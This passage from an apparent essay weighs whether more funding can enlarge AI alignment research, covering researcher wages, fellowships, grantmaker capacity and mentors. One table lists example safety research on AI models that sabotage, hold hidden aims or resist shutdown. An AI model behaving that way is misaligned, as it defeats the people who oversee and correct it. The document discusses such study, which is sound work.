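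Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) gives more detail on which engineers gained. The study covered 1968 to 1994, when defence took much of the federal research budget. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. The rises are therefore less likely to have been part of a general boom in engineering pay.

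It is less clear how much of the money went into pay. Forbes ASAP reports that most of it did. Goolsbee is more cautious in his own summary, where he estimates that economists who ignored the wage effect may have overstated what research spending achieves by 30 to 50 per cent. If so, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the apparent effect was real, which might satisfy a donor to alignment.

Goolsbee also found that public money made research more expensive for employers that received none of it. A computer manufacturer with no federal contract still had to pay its electrical engineers more, so it could afford less research. In alignment, a well-funded nonprofit that raises salaries could do the same to a university group that has no rich donor. But if the nonprofit hires someone who would otherwise have made AI models more powerful, a donor worried about AI may count the other employer's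 loss as a benefit.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments often support research in industries that are already growing, which makes it hard to tell what the support achieved, so the study used predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on how promising an industry looks. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes the finding that when government funding rose by 10 per cent, private companies' own research spending rose by 4.3 per cent. Wage and employment data suggested that companies had hired more researchers rather than simply paying more for the ones they had.

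The two studies are easier to reconcile if the new researchers came from other industries, which can happen even when the country's total number of engineers barely changes. Wilson, in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, found an extreme case of a similar shift between US states from 1981 to 2004. When a state's tax credits cut the cost of research by 1 per cent, companies eventually did about 2.5 per cent more research there, but nearly all of the increase came at the expense of other states.

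Alignment employers could make the same mistake as a state treasurer. A nonprofit that doubles its salaries may fill its vacancies within weeks and conclude that supply is elastic, when it has only hired from other alignment organisations. The field grows only if people come from outside it. Alignment has an advantage over American physics here because it is tiny. Even a tenfold increase would take a small fraction of the world's programmers, mathematicians and machine learning researchers, whereas defence programmes were already employing a large share of American aeronautical engineers. So ε could be higher for alignment than for science in general, if outsiders can switch fields fairly easily.

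### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied that problem at the NIH. Besides funding ideas that scientists propose, the NIH issues calls for research on topics it wants more work on, such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. Each call offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to the topic of each call, and compared this with who applied. Some scientists might pass up a well-funded call on an unfamiliar topic for a smaller one closer to their own work, and Myers used such choices to estimate how much more money it would take to get them to change topic. He also accounted for the larger number of rivals that a generous call attracts, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

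Offering more money attracted more applicants, but familiarity with the topic mattered much more. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, puts the price of a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work at roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. In an earlier version of the research, a change of one standard deviation, described as qualitatively small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

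These sums are research budgets, which pay for staff and equipment as well as the scientist's time, so they can't be compared with salaries. They also come from biomedicine, where changing topic can mean replacing a laboratory's equipment and retraining its staff. A mathematician who moves into alignment has less to replace. But moving from number theory to language models is a much bigger change than moving from one kind of tumour to another, and Myers's estimates don't cover changes that large.

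Like Jacob and Lefgren, Myers compared winners of the targeted calls with losers whose proposals were about as good. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. That is a problem for a funder who wants to build a permanent field, but it may matter less to one who thinks the most important alignment work has to happen in the next few years. The published study also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

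### Offers to senior researchers

The alignment field has no study like Myers's. The closest evidence comes from a reader of the 2022 LessWrong post on hiring, who reported that academics had often refused offers above $500,000 a year. The offers had gone to only a few people, mostly in machine learning and computer science. Mathematicians, who see fewer such offers, might respond differently. Another reader concluded that status motivates these academics more than money does.

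That conclusion may be right about the people who refused, but they are an unusual group. A machine learning professor who could earn several times as much in industry has usually had the chance to leave, and many of those who cared most about pay have probably left. So offers to those who stayed probably make researchers look less interested in money than they are. Offers to people already in industry would better test what salaries can do, though a funder would have to compete with their employers.

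Most alignment nonprofits would struggle to do that. The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* advertisement lists salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most people. Timaeus' *Research scientist and research engineer roles*, which closed to applicants in January 2026, offered $80,000 to $160,000, with about 30 per cent more for contractors. Both ranges are below the $500,000 that large technology companies were already paying such people in 2022, according to the debate about MIRI.

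Frontier labs can also pay in shares, which nonprofits don't have. An employee who held $1 million of Anthropic's shares in early 2026 would have had nearly $3 million when the company listed in November, although most employees can't yet sell the bulk of theirs. Once they can, some will be rich enough to take a nonprofit's salary without much hardship, which would make hiring easier for nonprofits without their having to raise pay.

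Some people choose a lab for reasons besides pay. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he thought the best place for such work was inside a machine learning lab. A nonprofit that matched his salary could still have lost him, because it could not have given him the same access to the most advanced models and the people building them.

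The growth in grants and headcount is very weak evidence of how researchers respond to money. The largest funder's AI grants have risen roughly fourteenfold since 2022, counting its plans for 2026, while headcount has risen 3.5-fold. If all the money had gone on wages, pay would have quadrupled, and ε would be about 0.9. But pay almost certainly did not quadruple. If Timaeus's 2026 band were four times what such jobs paid in 2022, they would have paid $20,000 to $40,000 then, when people were already talking about six-figure salaries at MIRI. Much of the money went on other things, many of the new people work at labs that receive no grants, and AI's rapid progress drew people in whatever the pay.

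### The queue at the entrance

At current pay, the field has far more junior applicants than places. Newcomers usually enter through a fellowship, in which they do supervised research for a few months. Technical fellowship programmes expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. In 2025, McAleese counted the equivalent of only about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety.

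If every fellowship accepted 3 per cent of applications, filling those places would take between 67,000 and 83,000 applications. People apply to several programmes, so there would be far fewer applicants. If each sent five applications, there would be between 13,000 and 17,000 applicants, still about ten times Abramovitch's estimate of the number of people employed in AI safety.

The formula for L assumes that employers hire everyone willing to work at the going rate, and here they clearly don't. While suitable people are waiting for jobs, a funder can double the number of junior posts by doubling the budget, without raising pay. That is a better result than any row in the table. It holds only as long as the people waiting can do the work, and opinions differ on whether they can.

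On the optimistic reading, most rejected applicants are wasted talent. A programme that receives thousands of applications can spend only a few minutes on each, and even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, so luck decides many cases. In 2023 the founder of a new alignment organisation guessed that there were between two and twenty suitable people for every job. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one counted those who could do so within six months if someone trained them. He based this on his own hiring round and on people he had seen other employers reject. He admitted that he had no solid method, and having just started an organisation, he was inclined to think the field needed more organisations.

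On the other reading, acceptance rates are low because few applicants are good enough. Applying online takes little effort, and a prestigious fellowship will attract many people who have no realistic chance. Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they aren't turning away strong candidates for lack of space. But they may be setting the bar too high, or they may not have enough experienced researchers to supervise more fellows.

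Both readings can be partly right, because they concern different people. Someone ranked just below the cutoff is probably about as good as someone just above it, while someone in the bottom half probably isn't. A fellowship could find out how far down its ranking it could safely admit people by accepting some borderline applicants at random and comparing their later work with that of the ones it rejected. Jacob and Lefgren made a similar comparison for NIH grants, and this one would cost very little relative to the programmes themselves.

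Fellows' later careers give some indication of quality. MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships, reports that 80 per cent of participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded an organisation in the field. Other programmes may do worse, especially short or remote ones. If 80 per cent of the 2026 fellows found jobs in the field, they would add between 1,600 and 2,000 people in one year, more than Abramovitch's estimate of the whole field in May. Some of those people will be counted twice because they take part in two fellowships. Either employers are about to hire far more people, or the existing counts leave out many people, or a large share of this year's fellows will not find work in AI safety.

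Coefficient is paying to bring more people into the field. Kairos, a nonprofit that helps people enter AI safety, announced in September 2026 that Coefficient had given it $50 million for the next two years. Kairos runs events, supports local groups and helps new organisations get started. It planned to double its staff within six months, after doubling it in the previous six. The money is meant to raise k in the formula, the number of capable people who would take the work at a given salary. Whether it does will depend on there being jobs for them. In a field where training takes years, employers can offer high pay during a boom, attract many students, and have no use for them by the time they graduate. American engineering went through such cycles after the space race. Alignment fellowships are much shorter than engineering degrees, so the field can adjust faster, but FTX's collapse in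 2022 showed that funding for alignment can change within days.

### A Fields medallist recruits mathematicians

Tsimerman dropped his plan to work at OpenAI and in September 2026 founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, its recruitment targets were 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Coefficient provided the first $10 million and that the plan was to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty together for a semester with researchers and engineers who build advanced models.

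At the earlier figure of $250,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would easily cover 30 people for a semester. A hundred people for a full year would cost $25 million, so the institute needs more donors to reach the top of its range. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that it was still looking for them in November. By then it was hiring dozens of theorists from computer science, physics and mathematics, and it was still due to begin its first research semester in January.

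This looks very cheap compared with the roughly $4 million in research funds that Myers estimated for a 30 per cent change of topic. Part of the reason is that the institute asks for less, since a professor can come for a semester, see whether the work suits them, and go back to a permanent job. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes an organisation run much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, where newcomers will quickly learn the existing theory. For an academic who would refuse a job in industry, familiar surroundings and a famous colleague may be worth more than a higher salary.

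The other reason is that mathematicians' alternatives have changed. AI systems solved several well-known open problems in 2026, and in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman said that AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post from September, describes senior researchers leaving for frontier labs and others losing confidence in the value of their life's work. Its author tried to interest colleagues in AI risk in 2025 and met disbelief, but in 2026 some of them asked what they should do. Mathematicians who no longer expect to matter in their field give up less by leaving it, so the same salary will attract more of them.

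Not all mathematicians share that mood. Understanding AI's reporter spoke to more than 20 of them at the field's main congress in July, and many were optimistic about how AI would affect their own work, at least for the next few years. The September post was meant to steer colleagues towards safety and may overrepresent the worried ones. Still, if even a few per cent of research mathematicians are reconsidering their careers, they could fill 100 positions many times over.

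The institute is good evidence that money can be useful once the right person wants to do the work, but much weaker evidence that money can make that person want to. Coefficient paid for the institute, but Tsimerman had already decided to leave number theory for AI safety. He had worried about AI for about a decade and had co-written a paper in 2025 on how it might kill nearly everyone. His medal is also probably one of the institute's main attractions. His recruits' talents don't guarantee results, and the institute will only begin to find out in 2027 whether excellent mathematicians can make progress on alignment.

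### Willing people without jobs in China

In China, the shortage seems to be almost entirely of money. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, a writer who had lived in Beijing described meeting many talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full time. Their only options were a poorly funded PhD track and a handful of other positions. Graduates who cared about the subject were expected to eventually get a "real" job and treat safety as a hobby. The writer concluded that the main obstacle was "not ideological but material".

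This is only one person's impression, and wanting to do alignment research doesn't prove that someone can. But China trains so many machine learning researchers that some of them must be able to, and ε hardly matters while there are almost no salaries to respond to. If a funder could simply pay Chinese researchers the going rate, the first few million dollars would probably bring in more good researchers there than in San Francisco.

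Foreign funders mostly can't pay for alignment research in China. A 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office there or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. In the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad to getting the same share at home. Chinese donors could replace foreign funding in principle, since the country has 539 billionaires. However, charities must operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors favour established causes such as education and health. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, more than three-quarters of it from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

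The Chinese government fills part of the gap. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI. It also builds its own AI models, so safety competes with other work for resources. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who already had jobs at universities and other institutions, so it created few new posts. ChinaTalk's writer thinks this arrangement leaves little room for a young researcher with an unusual idea that no official yet considers important.

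China is an awkward case for the fungibility argument. It supports the claim that a lack of researchers can really be a lack of money, but it also shows that another billion dollars in California may do nothing to fix that lack. The two meanings of fungible that seemed less important matter here, because a dollar from Coefficient and a yuan from a government-approved donor are not interchangeable.

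### Newcomers, trained researchers and people who set directions

Much of the disagreement about the supply of researchers comes from treating them as one group. A funder can find newcomers quickly, since thousands already apply at current salaries. Finding researchers who can run a project with little supervision takes longer, because they need either a fellowship and then some years of practice, or a background in a neighbouring field and time to learn this one. Raising their pay this year mostly moves them between employers, but over five years it may well bring in more of them, especially from industry, where people have responded to salaries.

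People who can decide what others should work on are the hardest to attract with money. They include the leading academics who turned down $500,000 and the founders Coefficient has been searching for. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more for exceptional teams. Founders therefore have little reason to stay away for lack of money, yet Muehlhauser described them as scarce in May 2026. The call was new in September, so it is too early to know how many good founders it will attract. MATS's record is somewhat encouraging, since a tenth of its earlier fellows founded organisations, though starting an organisation is easier than choosing a research direction that turns out to be right.

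Because the groups respond differently to pay, a large budget changes the make-up of the field as well as its size. Suppose ε is 2 for junior researchers and 0.2 for leaders, the people who set research directions, and a funder multiplies the wage budget for each group by ten. The number of juniors rises 4.6 times. The number of leaders rises only 1.5 times, and each earns almost seven times as much as before. If there were five juniors to every leader before, there would now be about sixteen.

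## Can funders tell good work from bad, and fast enough?

A field with sixteen juniors to every leader has more work to judge and relatively fewer people able to judge it. If the Selection premise is right, funders can still recognise capable researchers and sound research as fast as the money arrives. Accuracy and speed are separate problems. A funder with excellent judgement who can examine only ten proposals a year will leave most of a large budget unspent, while one who decides too hastily can spend all of it on worthless research.

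### Five million dollars for a genius

The best-known argument that funders cannot judge alignment work comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to kill everyone. In one item he rejects proposals like the offer to Terence Tao, arguing that a funder could not hire "a bunch of legible geniuses" (people whose talent outsiders can easily see) from other subjects for $5 million each and count on getting great alignment work.

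Such people earn their reputations in fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would do as well without that feedback. They also chose a subject in which their talent would show, even if the world needed that talent more elsewhere. And he thought alignment took habits of mind that he did not know how to teach, and which were so rare that someone picked for other talents would probably lack them.

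He thought newcomers probably didn't know where the real difficulties lay, so they couldn't tell whether their own work was any good. He thought funders couldn't tell either unless he evaluated everything for them, and he didn't have the stamina for that. In his view, the whole field lacked a "recognition function" for real progress, and a billion dollars would mostly buy noise.

If Yudkowsky is right only about talent, a rich funder can make up for its scarcity by hiring more people. Suppose one genius in twenty would do great alignment work. Hiring twenty costs $100 million, a tenth of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026, and the funder can keep the one who succeeds. But it has to identify that person, and the rarer good work is, the more accurate reviewers have to be. Suppose they judge both good and bad work correctly 80 per cent of the time. Among 100 recruits, five do great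 work and the reviewers recognise four of them. They also mistake 19 of the other 95 for great researchers, so only four of the 23 people they praise deserve it. Even if the reviewers are right 95 per cent of the time, about half of the people they praise don't deserve it.

Yudkowsky made an exception for very gifted people who are genuinely interested and have done their reading, especially those still in their twenties. He thought they had better odds than a random person. Jacob Tsimerman is older than that, but he had worried about AI for a decade before Coefficient backed his institute, so he fits the exception fairly well. Some of the mathematicians he is recruiting may fit it better.

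Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for credibly promising large rewards for good work once it existed, with advances to promising people handled separately. Judging finished work is easier than predicting who will produce it. But Zvi Mowshowitz replied that prizes would not motivate people to attempt something that will probably fail. If an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a $100 million prize is worth only $1 million on average, and 99 people in 100 get nothing. A funder could also reward serious attempts that failed, but someone with the same scarce judgement would have to identify them.

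Mowshowitz still thought that spending $5 million on one genius might be better than spending it on 25 people at $200,000 each. A funder can spend much longer with one person than with each of 25, and can check that this person understands how hard the problem is. He expected the genius to fail too, but without making things worse. But a genius who becomes interested in AI might discover how to make it more powerful, and Mowshowitz didn't know which consideration mattered more.

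### Which alignment work has a ground-truth signal

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right the first time an AI is able to overpower them, but he thought researchers could learn before then by building small models that fail in the ways they fear, and by trying to understand models' inner workings to a standard nobody has met yet. He also thought that in virtually every field, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. He was discussing whether people could check an AI's proposals, but if he is right, a funder could also judge alignment research without being able to do it.

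Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky, however, that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. He also agreed that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. And he accepted that the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions. Their disagreement is about how much of the work lies outside those questions.

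A ground-truth signal is an outside result, such as a clinical trial, that shows whether research has worked. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work they only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment supports a hypothesis or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research they have little to go on except thinking about it. He was asking which research AI systems could take over, but a funder can use the same division. Applied to alignment, with mathematics on a row of its own, it looks roughly like this:

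| Kind of work | Example | What a reviewer can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | A monitor that catches more sabotage in a test | Whether the score rose | Whether real sabotage resembles the test |
| Experiments on current models | Planting a hidden aim in a model and trying to find it | Whether the method finds it, and whether others get the same result | Whether more capable models behave the same way |
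| Mathematics | A theorem about when an AI would accept being shut down | Whether the proof is correct | Whether real systems meet the theorem's assumptions |
| Conceptual work | A forecast of which failures will appear first in AI that outperforms people | Whether the argument makes sense | Whether it is true |

Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. They have a much weaker record with philosophy and with predicting the future. Christiano's point about checking also applies better to the upper rows than to the last one. A reviewer of a proof or a program has something definite to test. To judge whether a safety plan covers every serious danger, the reviewer has to think of the dangers its author missed, which may be as hard as writing the plan.

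Even the signals in the upper rows are only partial. Medicine has a similar problem when a drug improves a blood test without prolonging anyone's life, but a longer trial can show that. The equivalent trial in alignment would be to run an AI that could overpower people and see whether it did. If Yudkowsky is right, a failed trial would kill everyone, so nobody could use the result. A funder can therefore learn fairly quickly whether a team runs experiments competently, but learning whether those experiments matter takes much longer and may be impossible.

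### Reviewers and portfolios

According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient aims for its global health grants to do over 2,000 times as much good per dollar as a gift to someone earning $50,000 a year. It doesn't use that measure for AI safety, where its grantmakers calculate narrower figures, such as how many people a conference will attract, and ask experts about the rest. When the experts disagree, a grantmaker has to decide whom to trust. Applicants may exaggerate, and other funders may have had good reason to reject a proposal that looks overlooked. Some grantmakers regret particular grants, including some for research so poor that it discredited a promising approach.

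Adding reviewers is a partial remedy. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But if all three share a mistaken assumption, they are no better than one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that alignment includes many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which people make systematic errors. The paper is about research by AI agents, but the same errors would mislead a panel of grant reviewers.

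Specialist knowledge helps, and funders can hire some of it. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) describes Jake Mendel's first year as a technical grantmaker there. A colleague commented on the post that because Mendel knew two research areas well, the team received better proposals in them, evaluated them faster and funded a wider range. A critic of Coefficient also commented that most of its grantmakers still lacked a detailed understanding of the hard parts of alignment, and thought that one more grantmaker who had it could roughly double the amount of really well directed money.

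Mendel reported that his team had grown from one investigator to three within a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and the team thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before. If so, the team's judgement kept up with the larger budget. However, the team was assessing its own work and had no ground truth to check its assessment against.

One of Mendel's examples shows how hard it is to find an outside signal of good work. A researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, to think bigger, and gave them $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that proves mathematically that software behaves as intended, and investors gave it one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme's cohort. The valuation is an outside signal, but mainly of Theorem's commercial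 prospects. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* page for new founders warns that a company's revenue won't necessarily track its effect on AI risk.

A funder that can't tell which projects will succeed can still back many and accept that most will fail. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a forum post from 2021, compares this to holding a portfolio of risky shares. The funder can accept lower standards if the projects don't all fail for the same reason and it can spot frauds. If each of 50 projects independently has a 4 per cent chance of an important result, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96^50, or 87 per cent. If all 50 rest on the same assumption and it is wrong, the chance is zero. Shared assumptions are a concern in a field with one dominant funder, because the same few people choose most of the projects.

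Venture capitalists manage portfolios like this because they eventually learn from profits which bets were good, but an alignment funder may never find out. That matters less for practical methods, since engineers at a frontier lab can adopt a technique that works on their models even if its funder never noticed it. An important conceptual insight can't be recognized this way, so it could remain among the 49 failures.

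The portfolio has had successes. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Julian Hazell, 2026) repeats an example from Coefficient's chief executive. The programme that became MATS got $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some Stanford students. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and few people would have expected it to become central to the field. But funders choose which examples to share. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post raised a less flattering one, Coefficient's grant to OpenAI, which the commenter thought looked terrible in hindsight.

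### Are there too few grantmakers?

Muehlhauser's May 2026 post began the main argument about whether funders can judge work fast enough. He estimated that each new grantmaker would direct at least $30 million in the first year. He also wrote that when a strong candidate turned down an offer, Coefficient often hired nobody instead. It regularly ended hiring rounds with fewer people than it had planned to hire.

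Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He said five organisations could each absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which between them test AI systems, train researchers and support journalism. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary grantmakers, who sometimes include him, move millions of dollars after only a month or two. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or the fund is doing harm and should stop.

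Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave several reasons why a good one might be short of money. It might want other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient. It might have good uses for more money, but not good enough to meet Coefficient's standard. It might have discovered a new need soon after its last grant, or it might be waiting for Coefficient to investigate. Only the last two reasons reflect a shortage of grantmakers. In the other cases Coefficient could make the grant now but has chosen not to. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

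Muehlhauser also said that the new staff would spend most of their time working out what the field lacked and finding founders to build it, which takes much longer per dollar than answering applications. So both men could be right, since Coefficient could have spent its money faster on organisations like those Alexander named, but needed more staff for the projects it thought would do more good.

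Marcus Abramovitch used rough arithmetic to test whether grantmakers are in short supply. He assumed 50 full-time grantmakers and estimated that 1,400 people work in AI safety, which gives 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organisations. The real workload should be lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and many grants are renewals.

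A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the better comparison was with everyone who could be working in the field if they were funded. Renewals also take time, because grantmakers advise on plans and help with important hires. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and answered that if there was more money than good projects, perhaps grantmakers should do the projects themselves. A later commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the case for hiring depended on whether grantmakers who search for founders succeed, and he had not seen evidence that they do. Muehlhauser had reported strong success, much of it with people from outside Coefficient's immediate network, but gave no figures.

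Someone else asked why Coefficient didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly, which it had already begun to do. In June, Hazell wrote that AI safety funders had relaxed their standards of investigation over the past year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published when it launched Project Tailwind, reports that investigations are shorter and that a typical grant now needs the active consent of only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

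The effect on spending was large. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field, about as much as in all of 2025. Its staff cannot have grown about twelvefold, as its monthly commitments did, which suggests that much of the limit Muehlhauser described in May came from procedures Coefficient could change. However, one month may be unusual, and committing money is quicker than paying it out. Coefficient maintains that staff time is still its main constraint. It will take years to find out whether the faster decisions were worse, and for some grants nobody may ever know.

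### Choosing the people who choose

Coefficient's hiring round, like the fellowships, combined many applicants with a shortage of suitable ones. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. In June, a rejected candidate posted a letter in which Coefficient reported receiving over 1,500 applications for grantmaking and generalist jobs. Several readers concluded that there was no shortage. One asked why Coefficient didn't make offers to its runners-up, and Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that many rounds ended with too few candidates who met its standard.

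Mendel explained that his team wanted people who could succeed as researchers, but most such people would rather do research. Some strong researchers who did apply lacked other skills the job required. When Mendel got his job, he was the only candidate still under consideration. He thought that seriously lowering the hiring bar would do long-term harm, though he admitted that Coefficient might be striking the wrong balance.

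Part of the difficulty is that an employer can't easily check a grantmaker's work. Hazell points out that colleagues can review a researcher's paper before anyone relies on it, whereas a busy manager may struggle to catch a bad decision about a grant. A funder with no reliable way to tell which grants are good also has no reliable way to tell which grantmakers are good, so it has to rely on trust, which takes time to build. Higher salaries might attract more applicants, but the funder would still have to decide which of them to trust with $30 million.

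### The arithmetic of larger budgets

If each grantmaker gives away $30 million a year, distributing $1 billion a year requires about 33 grantmakers, and $10 billion requires about 330. Even at $100 million each, $10 billion requires 100. In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants. At $30 million each, that workforce could handle $1 billion a year, but it would need to be five to eleven times as large to handle $10 billion.

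Actual rates vary widely between funders. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin (2026)* lists each funder's AI safety staff and the grants it may make in 2026, though many of the figures are estimates. The last two columns of the table below assume that each funder keeps its present rate as it grows.

| Funder | Staff | Expected grants, 2026 | Grants per staff member | Staff for $1 billion | Staff for $10 billion |
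|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | $250 million | $125 million | 8 | 80 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $350 million | $27 million | 37 | 370 |
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $1 billion | $14 million | 70 | 700 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 8 | $100 million | $12.5 million | 80 | 800 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | $30 million | $3.8 million | 267 | 2,670 |

Coefficient's average is about half of Muehlhauser's $30 million, probably because its 70 staff include people who don't investigate grants. New investigators may need new managers and support staff, so adding 33 investigators could mean hiring many more than 33 people.

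Hiring that many people would take years at past rates. Hazell estimated that Coefficient's programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. If the number of grantmakers worldwide grew at the same rate from Abramovitch's figure of 50, it would reach 330 in six to eight years.

A funder can move money faster by making larger grants, since grantmakers are limited more by the number of decisions than by the number of dollars. Coefficient's website lists 226 AI safety grants for 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If they account for the whole $400 million, the average was about $1.8 million, and $1 billion would require about 565 grants of that size. At $10 million each, it would require 100. Coefficient is already making much larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for AI and other global catastrophic risks date from 2026.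 The largest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote Bowkis's paper on how hard alignment research is to judge.

With grants this large, the recipient does much of the selection. At $250,000 per researcher per year, $160 million would pay for 640 researcher-years. Much of the money will probably go on computing, but Irving will still choose far more people than Coefficient's grantmaker did. That may improve the choices. *How to turn money into AI safety?* points out that a research organisation can get to know individuals better than a funder can get to know organisations. But a few leaders then decide who gets to do alignment research, and they have to find time to choose them.

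Small grants have the opposite problem. To spend $1 billion in grants of $50,000, funders would have to make 20,000 decisions. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a public database of projects looking for money and a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. That round will pay for 20 to 200 projects, which could be an excellent way to discover unknown people.

Sophie Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, suggests simplifying each decision. Applicants now have to work out what the field needs, design a project and be the right person to run it, and grantmakers have to judge all three at once. Funders could instead publish projects that specialists have already designed, then ask only whether each applicant can carry one out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for project proposals it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run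 the project. This would save reviewers' time, but someone must still judge which projects are worth doing, and there is no ground-truth signal for that judgment.

### Mentors and managers

Once a funder has chosen promising newcomers, experienced people have to supervise them. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement, its largest programme so far had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, many of them in research groups at Anthropic, Redwood and elsewhere. At that ratio across all fellowships, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in the field in 2026 would need between 1,700 and 2,100 mentors, which is more than Abramovitch's estimate of the number of people in AI safety. Other programmes must give each mentor more fellows, use the same mentors several times a year, or recruit mentors from outside the field.

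The fellows are inexpensive. For its programme starting in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing, or up to about $67,000 per technical fellow over three months, plus housing, meals and travel. Another 120 fellows would cost up to about $8 million before those extras, less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026. Finding another 100 mentors would be the difficult part.

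Finding more mentors might be less difficult than it sounds, because MATS turns away most people who offer to mentor. It accepted 27 per cent of them for its winter 2026 programme, down from all of them in summer 2022. Either most of the people it rejects would make poor mentors, or MATS could grow faster. As with the fellows, MATS could only find out by accepting some borderline applicants as a trial.

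Training also produces future mentors, but slowly. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its fellows from before 2026 now work in the field. Suppose 100 mentors supervise 120 fellows twice a year, 75 per cent of the fellows stay in the field, and a fifth of those who stay can mentor others three years later. The 240 fellows trained this year would then yield 36 new mentors after three years. More money this year can pay for more fellows, but they would still need three years to become mentors.

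Donors can make better use of existing mentors. They can pay for research managers who help fellows plan their projects and stay on schedule, so mentors can focus on discussing the research. They can also compensate organisations for the time their researchers spend teaching. The 2021 post argued that internships reduce the research output of the people who run them, so organisations need money set aside for internships.

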